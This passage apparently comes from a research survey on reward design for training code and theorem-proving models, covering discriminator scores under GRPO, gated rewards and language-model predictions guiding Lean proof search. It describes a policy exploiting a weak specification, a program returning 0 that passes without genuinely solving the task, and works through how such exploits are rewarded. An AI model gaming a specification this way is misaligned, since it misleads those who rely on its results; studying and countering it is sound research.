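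The same method might also help with weak formal specifications, which a verifier cannot detect. The program that returned 0 in Tan's cowbell task satisfied its specification, but it would look nothing like a human solution. Nobody has tested this use. Standard GRPO would also limit the benefit. Suppose one attempt in eight passes by exploiting the specification, and the discriminator scores it only 0.02. If the other seven fail, the exploit gets the same advantage as a perfect solution would. If one of the seven is a genuine solution that scores 0.5, the exploit's advantage falls to about −0.27. The discriminator would therefore work best on tasks that the policy can sometimes solve without exploiting the specification.

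*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends a similar rule of rewarding qualities such as good reasoning only when the code works. The policy then gets no reward for failed attempts that look convincing, but it also gets no signal when every attempt fails.

Predicted scores are safest when they guide a search for proofs, because a wrong prediction cannot make Lean accept a false proof. *IneqAgent* (2026) has a language model score each revision of a Lean proof from 0 to 1 for the progress it makes, with Lean's output available to check any claimed progress. In *LEVER* (2026), a language model predicts the cost and length of proving each open goal, and these predictions account for less than 1% of the system's spending. Another of LEVER's estimates was at first too optimistic about unproved goals, so the search wasted effort restarting them from scratch, and its record of partial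 proofs grew huge.

A developer could then train the policy on the proofs such a search finds. The predictions would help solve hard tasks, and every training example would still have passed the verifier.
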